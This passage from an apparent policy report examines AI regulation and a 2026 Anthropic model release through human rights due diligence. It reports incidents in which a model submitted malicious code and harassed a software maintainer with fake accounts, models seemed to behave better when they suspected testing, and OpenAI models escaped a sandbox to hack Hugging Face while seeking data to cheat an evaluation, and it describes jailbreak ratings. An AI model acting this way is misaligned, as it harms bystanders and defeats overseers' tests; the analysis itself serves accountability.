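Britain's Online Safety Act similarly requires a platform to reassess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to its service.

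### The AI Act's duties on those who use AI

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding who gets welfare benefits and assessing people's credit. Article 27 requires certain deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use AI in their work, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use such a system.

Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. The deployer must also explain how people will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how anyone can complain. It must then report the results to a national authority. These requirements are sensible, and the one about complaints goes further than most release reviews. But the deployer does not have to speak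 to anyone the system affects.

The duty also covers few companies. Public bodies must carry out the assessment, and so must private firms that provide public services or that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that uses software to reject applicants does not have to, and neither does the developer of a general-purpose model, unless it uses a high-risk system in one of these ways itself. The assessments were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027 along with other high-risk duties, so nobody yet knows how well they work.

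### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's definition of these risks includes harm to fundamental rights, but only when the risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. A developer could argue that editing a photograph to undress someone does not qualify, since simple apps could already do it. The definition therefore tends to exclude a harm that was already common, even when a powerful company greatly increases it.

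In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Beyond these four, they consider several broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide for themselves whether any is systemic. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

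A developer that follows the code must therefore consider rights but may conclude that no further work is necessary. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025 but still released a tool that produced two of the harms on the list. It is unclear whether the chapter covered the company's image generator.

These rules work better if outsiders can see developers' reasoning. The Commission could ask each developer to publish the risks to rights that it considered and rejected, and to explain each rejection in a sentence or two. If xAI had needed to explain in writing why intimate images were not a serious risk of its new feature, someone would have had to consider that risk.

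### The ban on nudification tools

The amendment that postponed Article 27 also banned AI "nudification" tools and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing one against X.

One advantage of the ban is that it covers small apps, which the Digital Services Act's duty to assess systemic risks does not. Another is that a regulator has less to prove, because it can test what a product does without having to show that the company's risk assessment was poor. A ban suits a harm that no legitimate purpose could justify. But nobody would want to ban most of what a general-purpose model does, such as answering medical questions in a language it handles badly, so the quality of the assessment still matters.

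### HUDERIA and the OECD's guidance

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a version of HUDERIA, the assessment method that gives rightsholders a part in judging how severe harms are. An assessor first studies the setting in which people will use the system, to decide whether it needs a full assessment. The assessor then works out whom the system could affect and how to involve them, rates each harm by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plans how to prevent or repair it. The assessor repeats these steps when the system or its setting changes.

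If xAI had applied the method to Grok, it would have consulted women's groups and child protection organisations before the launch. The method is voluntary. It supports a Council of Europe treaty on AI that requires governments to ensure the risks are assessed but leaves them considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies. Britain has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It asks developers to follow the OECD's usual six steps of due diligence and gives practical examples for each. It also shows where existing AI risk management frameworks cover a step. A developer that follows those frameworks properly will meet many of the OECD's expectations. The OECD says its approach closes gaps in the frameworks, particularly on stakeholder engagement and remedy.

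That claim is largely fair, since a typical safety framework requires neither. The guidance is voluntary, but people can complain to a national contact point under the OECD guidelines it is based on. Rohingya youth groups did this over Facebook. Contact points can mediate but cannot order a company to pay.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, called the guidance disappointing but useful. It welcomed the emphasis on involving affected people in every step. Its main complaint is that the guidance does not list the harms AI can do to people, workers and the environment. A short list, marked as incomplete, would make it harder for a developer to say it had not thought of a particular harm. A list can narrow an assessor's thinking, as BSR has warned, but one of this kind would do little damage.

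OECD Watch also objects that the guidance does not address governments as users, and possible abusers, of AI. This is a serious omission because military and police customers raise some of the hardest questions about leverage, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200. The network also says the guidance only hints at what other standards lack. A developer that wants to do no more than those standards require can read the guidance as confirmation that its due diligence is nearly finished.

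### The UK committee's proposals

In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a law that would bind AI developers as well as deployers. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less money and are less able to find faults or prevent harm. British law applies mainly when somebody puts a system to use, and regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block it. Cooperation with the government's AI Security Institute is voluntary for developers.

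In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants every company in the supply chain to carry out due diligence when it designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system. The duty would depend on the company's role and how serious the risk is. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice, hear concerns and punish violations.

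The committee would also ban some uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ban would extend to developing very powerful AI that could cause widespread harm, including by escaping human control. The committee thus treats catastrophe as a human rights question, which few of the assessments described so far have done.

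Prior approval is the hardest part to put into practice because regulators, like developers, cannot list all the uses of a general-purpose model. A regulator could more easily approve particular functions. Editing photographs of real people, for example, is a specific function that an examiner can test. A regulator with the power to approve functions separately could have held back Grok's image editing without delaying the rest of the chatbot.

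The proposed duty is to prevent an "unacceptable" risk to human rights, so someone would have to decide which risks are acceptable. The proposals are not currently binding. The government promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024 but had not introduced a bill by the time the committee reported.

### Between the developer and the deployer

Suppose a city council uses a system built on a frontier model to help decide who gets housing benefit. From December 2027 the council must identify the groups the system could harm. It may well realise that people who apply in Palestinian Arabic are at risk, as in BSR's example of the welfare chatbot, but it cannot see the training data or retrain the model.

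The company that sold the system to the council must also manage risks to fundamental rights, because it built a high-risk product. It relies on the model's developer for information. The AI Act requires the developer to document the model's abilities and limitations, but not to work out whom those limitations could hurt. The developer's assessment covers systemic risks, which are unlikely to include a few thousand late benefit payments. So the developer has no duty to find out about the claimants. The council knows them, but it needs the developer to repair the model.

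Although developers often cannot know their customers' plans, as BSR accepts, they know which languages they tested, which functions they added and what their safeguards fail to stop. A workable rule would require developers to assess how these things affect people and publish the results. It would also require them to answer deployers' questions within a fixed time and to act when several deployers report the same fault.

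In the Grok case this gap mattered less than it usually would, because one group owned both the model and the platform. A legal duty on X reached the people who could change Grok's safeguards. If xAI had sold its image editor to a hundred small apps, probably none of them would have had 45 million users in the EU, and no one would have had to assess systemic risks under Article 34. The ban on nudification now covers that harm, but if the same apps sold companionship to lonely teenagers, none might be large enough to require an assessment, and the developer could decide that the risk was not systemic.

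## The Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 release, examined by human rights methods

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The company had tested the model for dangerous abilities and put extra safeguards on the version anyone can buy. A human rights assessor would have started with the people the release could harm, most of whom are not Anthropic's customers. The assessor could have kept most of Anthropic's tests but would have needed others.

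### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and is available to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Anthropic introduced this arrangement with version 5 in June 2026 and released version 5.1 in September.

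When someone asks Fable about biology or cybersecurity, software checks the request and often passes it to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

The filters sometimes stop harmless requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic also chose to block penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its network to find weak points, until it could better limit that ability to trustworthy users. A hospital that wants this kind of help from Anthropic's best model has to apply for it, and the patients who depend on the outcome have no part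 in the application.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic says it added the safeguards because someone could misuse the model to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous biological weapons. These two harms determined who gets which version and which requests Fable passes on. Anthropic's framework also covers dangers from the model itself. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also updates the thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research.

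Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the new model's system card section by section. Anthropic decided that the model had reached neither the threshold for novel weapons (CB-2) nor the threshold for automating AI research. It rated the risk from misalignment low.

In one biology exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the second. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, and 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's assessments of novelty were often wrong.

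Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have counted as reaching it. The complaint is fair because a company can adjust a vague threshold to suit its results. He disagreed with the decision on AI research. A few days earlier METR, an independent evaluation group, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3.

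METR also reported on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2, and the UK AI Security Institute tested its behaviour. Other parts of the system card cover political influence campaigns, honesty, and instructions hidden in files or web pages that can hijack an AI agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 also reported on bias and users' wellbeing. Poor results on such tests can lead to fixes, but Anthropic's formal thresholds do not depend on them.

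### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Company frameworks and laws set very different minimums for the harms they single out.

| Framework or law | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), "catastrophic risks" | Thousands of deaths, given as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, given as an example |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "severe harms" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
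| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion in a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed in June 2025, "critical harm" | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |

New York later replaced its definition with one modelled on California's. Anthropic's current thresholds are based on a model's abilities, such as giving real help with a novel weapon, rather than on a number of deaths.

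OpenAI's framework adds further criteria, under which the company closely tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion resembles remediability in the UN Guiding Principles. The Principles don't require a harm to be new, and someone hurt by an old type of crime has as strong a claim as someone hurt by a new one.

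California's law also covers the harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed a model through each step of an attack on a hospital, the attack could therefore fall outside the definition, even if 60 patients died.

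The law's focus on single incidents excludes harm that builds up slowly. Suppose people ask a model 200,000 health questions a week in a language it handles badly. If 1 per cent of the answers are dangerous and one in 500 of those leads to a serious injury, the model contributes to four injuries a week, or 208 a year. That is more than four times California's threshold, but the law excludes these injuries because each is a separate incident.

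Losses to rich people also reach a financial threshold more easily than losses to poor people. If a faulty farming app cost 100,000 smallholders $1,000 each, many of them might lose their livelihoods, but the total would be $100 million, a tenth of the threshold. A brief failure at a large bank could cost more without threatening anyone's livelihood.

These definitions influence what developers plan for and disclose, so a company that builds its release review around them will learn much less about injuries that occur one at a time. The definitions do not excuse smaller harms, which other laws may cover.

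### Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. According to Quartz (2026), it worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal followed a dispute with the US government over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026), officials cited a possible jailbreak that could unlock the models' hacking abilities, and an export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access. Anthropic disputed the officials' concerns, and the government eventually lifted the restrictions.

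The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0. For example, Anthropic would give a low rating to a jailbreak that found Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021, because every scanner can now detect that flaw.

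All four scores describe the attacker's position. Suppose each runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak that helps experts disable a common type of hospital infusion pump scores 4 for capability, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease of use and 1 for how easy it is to find, a total of 8. A second jailbreak, which lets almost anyone deface many kinds of website, scores 2, 4, 4 and 4, a total of 14. The second has the higher total, although only the first is likely to kill anyone.

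Reviewers could correct this, because Anthropic lets them raise the level when a particular output is dangerous enough on its own. But they would have to think of the patients without prompting, since none of the four scores concerns the victims. The scale works for its purpose of helping companies and governments discuss how serious a gap in the safeguards is, but it would mislead a manager who took the result as severity in the UN sense.

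### Whom the release could harm

A rights-based review begins by listing the people a release could harm. The list includes hospital patients, because criminals could use the model to attack a hospital's software. It also includes people who ask for medical help in languages the model handles poorly, and the children or elderly parents they are asking for. If a mother gives her baby the wrong dose, the baby could be harmed without having agreed to Anthropic's terms, even if the mother did.

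The next group is people who encounter an AI agent working for someone else. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who looks after the code. The institute describes this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says no harm resulted. The maintainer was neither an Anthropic customer nor a participant in the test.

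Agents can also affect people whose data they handle. In *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026), Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warns that an agent can build a profile of someone from scattered details. She cites research in which language models inferred people's location, income and sex from Reddit profiles with up to 85 per cent accuracy. She is particularly concerned that police and immigration authorities could use agents on people who have little power to object.

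The list should also include people whom the safeguards could harm, such as a hospital's security staff when Fable refuses to help them. An unpaid maintainer who looks after a software library alone may be in a similar position. Anthropic opened its programmes to organisations, security teams and researchers, and the maintainer may not appear to be any of these.

Everyone else is on the list because of the risk of a biological attack. A developer can know that it must not help cause a pandemic without consulting them, but it does need to hear from people in the other groups. Large public forums, like those Meta held with Stanford University, can dilute the concerns of those with the most at stake, as Tech Policy Press points out. For this release, Anthropic would probably learn more from half a dozen interviews with people who have run a hospital ward during a computer failure than from a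 survey of 6,000 people about AI.

### Ranking three of the harms

Anthropic gives priority to preventing mass-casualty attacks, which would also rank first in a rights-based review. The ranking of other harms is less obvious.

In the first example, criminals use the model to attack record-keeping software that 40 hospitals share. The hospitals cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere for two weeks. Some patients die and thousands wait longer for treatment. The scale of the harm is very high for those who die, its scope is large, and the deaths cannot be reversed.

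In the second example, the model gives dangerous medical advice at the rate calculated above, and 208 people a year suffer serious injuries. The harm ranges in scale from a few days' illness to permanent disability or death. A corrected answer helps only if the person sees it before acting on the first one.

In the third example, an agent attacks a software project and harasses its maintainer, as Mythos 5 did. The maintainer loses several days' work, worries about who is behind the accounts, and may give up the project. The harm affects one or a few people, and others can mostly repair it by removing the code, closing the accounts and explaining what happened. If the malicious code reached hospitals that relied on the project, an assessor should record that as a separate, much more severe impact.

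The attack on the hospitals therefore ranks first, the medical advice second and the treatment of the maintainer third. The first two are fairly close, and the medical advice would rank first if the attack reached only one small clinic for an afternoon. The medical advice is also much more likely to occur, because the model would give some of it every week, whereas the attack might never happen. The United Nations guide treats likelihood as secondary, so this does not change the order, but it is a strong reason not to delay addressing the medical advice.

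### A test, a condition and a remedy for each harm

The table sets out one possible review of these harms. Its last column shows how much Anthropic's existing review already covers.

| Harm | Evaluation | Condition for release | Route to remedy | Already covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospital software | Testers try to disable a replica hospital network, and hospital staff ask for help defending one | Fable adds little to what attackers can already do, and hospitals get prompt access to defensive help | The hospital reports the attack for its patients, and an independent panel decides their claims | Hacking tests, filters and checks on Mythos customers |
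| Dangerous medical advice in a poorly covered language | Clinicians who speak the language grade the answers | Where the error rate is too high, the model warns users and refers them to local care | A complaints channel in that language, open to non-users | Outside the formal thresholds |
| Attack on a software maintainer | Agents do long tasks in sealed copies of real online services | Agents need approval before they publish code, open accounts or contact strangers | A public contact point that can trace and stop the agent | Much of the evaluation |

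### The hospital attack

Anthropic already takes many of the steps needed to address the first harm. Its filters for Fable 5 prohibit ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and interference with medical devices. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The score is good evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't measure how long an attack would leave a hospital ward without its records.

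Testers could try to get Fable, with its safeguards on, to attack a replica hospital network, and record how many hours the staff needed to restore each service. A delay in restoring payroll matters much less than a delay in restoring intensive care systems, and hospital workers can explain which systems fall in between.

The same test should include honest requests. Suppose 500 hospital technicians each ask for help with a defensive task, and Fable sends 150 of them to a weaker model that cannot complete it. Anthropic could then narrow the filters or approve hospitals for Mythos more quickly. Either step carries some risk, since an attacker can pose as a hospital technician. Blocking attackers and helping technicians both protect patients, but the two can conflict, so one report should include both results.

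After an attack, a patient would probably not know which model the criminals had used. The hospital's investigators would be better placed to find out, so the hospital should be able to report on the patients' behalf. The investigators might need Anthropic's records, and 30 days is a short time to discover an attack, trace it and request them. Some business customers can use Fable without Anthropic keeping their conversations. A separate arrangement for businesses lets automated monitoring run on conversations stored in the customer's own systems, so a dishonest customer could control the evidence against it. When a hospital reports an attack, Anthropic should preserve whatever it has, including billing data and records of past warnings.

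Whether Anthropic owed the patients anything would depend on whether it had contributed to the attack. There would be a strong case that it had if it knew about a serious jailbreak for weeks and had not fixed it. Anthropic's jailbreak ratings could become useful evidence if it kept the date of each rating and each repair. Legal liability would be less certain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in legal liability for agents, especially the liability of model developers.

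### The medical advice

Testing before release can find bad medical advice but cannot rule it out. If clinicians grade 300 answers in a language and find no dangerous ones, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). At 200,000 questions a week, a rate just under 1 per cent would still produce nearly 2,000 dangerous answers. Anthropic would therefore have to keep checking samples of real conversations after release, while protecting users' privacy.

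A high error rate in one language would be a poor reason to withhold the model from everyone. Refusing all medical questions in that language could also harm people who have no doctor nearby. Anthropic already sends certain biology and cybersecurity requests to other models, so it could send health questions in that language to whichever of its models answered them best. If none was good enough, Fable could still explain when to seek urgent care and where its advice was unreliable.

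The complaints channel would have to work in the language concerned and accept complaints from people without an account. If a nurse reported a dangerous dose, Anthropic could search recent conversations for the same mistake and warn others who had received it. An early warning might prevent an injury, which is better than compensating someone for it. If Anthropic had known about the fault and not acted, it should also contribute to the cost of treatment.

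### The software maintainer

Anthropic's review of the third harm comes closest to a rights-based review. The system card for Mythos 5.2 covers whether the model will publish harmful content in public package registries, where programmers download ready-made code. It also covers attempts to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test agents.

The earlier model's record shows why such tests need repeating. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception. The UK institute ran its test the following month, and later replayed the scenario after telling the model that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it frequently said that such an attack would be harmful.

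Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they suspect they are being observed. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using a sealed copy of a real project, with a realistic history and messages from simulated maintainers, though a capable model may still detect that it is a copy.

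The tests need due diligence too. OpenAI also harmed an outside party during testing, when its models escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Domino and Weedon, the models were looking for data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. A review that treated evaluation as one of the developer's activities would list the people an experiment could reach and ensure that the agents could not contact those people without their consent.

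Banning agents from sending messages and publishing code altogether would be excessive, because they need to do both to be useful. Requiring the user's approval is a reasonable safeguard for most people, but it would not help if the user wanted to harass the maintainer. Anthropic would also need to limit how many accounts an agent could open and attach a reference number to its messages. The maintainer could then report the number to Anthropic without knowing who had sent the agent. Anthropic could stop the agent, preserve the records and, where its own safeguards had failed, pay for the clean-up.

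### The criticism of model-centred reviews

Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate in law at Harvard, and Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University, object to treating risk as an objective property of an AI model. People choose which risks to name and measure, and Domino and Weedon argue that companies and officials hide those choices behind technical language. Words such as "safeguards" direct attention to technical fixes. Responsibility then passes to the developers and specialists who evaluate the models, and questions about rights and remedy are largely neglected.

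Their account of the Hugging Face breach supports part of this argument. An independent investigation found several human decisions behind the breach, even though its remit excluded governance, while much of the press coverage described a rogue agent. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. An assessor who looked only at the model would have missed how that team responded.

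Domino and Weedon have a weaker case if they want less technical testing, because nobody can judge the risk to a hospital without knowing whether the model can break into its software.

A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, makes a related criticism, warning that AI risk management increasingly fits the workflows of large technology companies and their mostly technical experts, and that this will not reduce harm enough. The paper proposes bringing in other kinds of expertise and allowing changes to professional training and organisations' procedures as well as to models. In the hospital example, having staff practise working from paper records might save more lives than slightly improving the filter.

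In 2025, Dunstan Allison-Hope, co-author of BSR's account of Google's celebrity recognition tool, and colleagues suggested that AI frameworks could learn from human rights standards. The most useful lesson for this release is probably that those standards tie a company's duty to repair a harm to its involvement in that harm. Anthropic's thresholds determine when it must strengthen its safeguards, but a patient also needs to know what happens if those safeguards fail.

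ECNL's Wisniak argued that companies must assess agents by specific use and sector, according to Yang's report of a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations. An agent that books a haircut poses very different risks from one that chooses targets for immigration raids. Agents also change as they build up memory, gain new tools and take on new work, so ECNL wants due diligence to continue throughout an agent's life.

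Anthropic cannot foresee every use of its model, but it does not have to assess them all. It could start with a few sectors where people could suffer the most severe harm and have the least power to object, and ask customers there to declare their planned uses. It should then repeat the assessment when a customer connects the model to a new database or gives it more freedom to act. Reviewing each new version at release reassesses the model, but it will miss a police force that starts using the old version in a new way.

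### The case for narrow thresholds

The best argument for concentrating on catastrophes is that some of them, such as a pandemic, cannot be undone, while a developer can quickly correct a model's bad medical advice. The developer's specialists also have limited time, and the few who can properly test a model for help with biological weapons should not spend it checking headlines. If every possible harm could stop a release, the company would either release nothing or lower its standards until they meant very little.

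This is a good argument for stopping a release over only a few kinds of harm, though others could have different consequences. In the worked example, a dangerous increase in the model's ability to attack hospitals would delay Fable, while poor medical advice in one language would lead to restrictions in that language. Clinicians, translators and complaints staff would do most of the extra work, leaving the biological weapons specialists free to run their tests.

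The pace of releases is also a serious problem for conventional human rights assessment. Anthropic released version 5.2 just under ten weeks after version 5.1. The interviews for the Marlin mine assessment took about eight months, and BSR worked on Meta's encryption plan for two years. A full study that began when one version was released could still be under way after two or three more had come out.

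A developer could avoid this by keeping one ongoing assessment. It would consult patients' groups, maintainers and speakers of different languages throughout the year, and before each release it would examine only what had changed. Anthropic already does something similar with misalignment. Its system card for version 5.2 describes how the risk has changed since the previous assessment instead of repeating the whole analysis. This would be fast enough, but small changes can add up. The developer would still need to redo the full assessment from time to time.

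Defenders of narrow thresholds also argue that a developer can measure capabilities more reliably than effects on people. For example, testers can count the software flaws a model finds, but they can't know in advance how many patients it will harm. Precise criteria also make it harder for a company under commercial pressure to explain away a bad result.

The advantage is smaller than it looks. Anthropic obtained detailed figures from its biology exercise but still had to judge whether those figures showed that CB-2 had been reached, and Mowshowitz could not tell what result would have changed the decision. Clinicians can grade medical answers at least as consistently as experts can rate the feasibility of a biological plan. The later steps, such as whether people follow the advice, are much harder to measure, but evaluators of biological weapons risk face the same difficulty because they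 cannot observe whether an attacker would succeed.

A last argument is that catastrophic risks fall on everyone, so reducing them protects people no assessor would have thought to consult. A villager who has never heard of Anthropic benefits from its biological safeguards as much as a subscriber does. This makes the choice of thresholds fairer than its critics sometimes acknowledge.

The protection is still unequal. Quartz reported that after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities. Those governments will have more time to prepare hospitals and power companies for new kinds of attack, while people in other countries will face the same attackers with less warning. Listing rightsholders by country before the release would show this gap while Anthropic could still offer early access to more governments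 or share its defensive findings with hospitals elsewhere.
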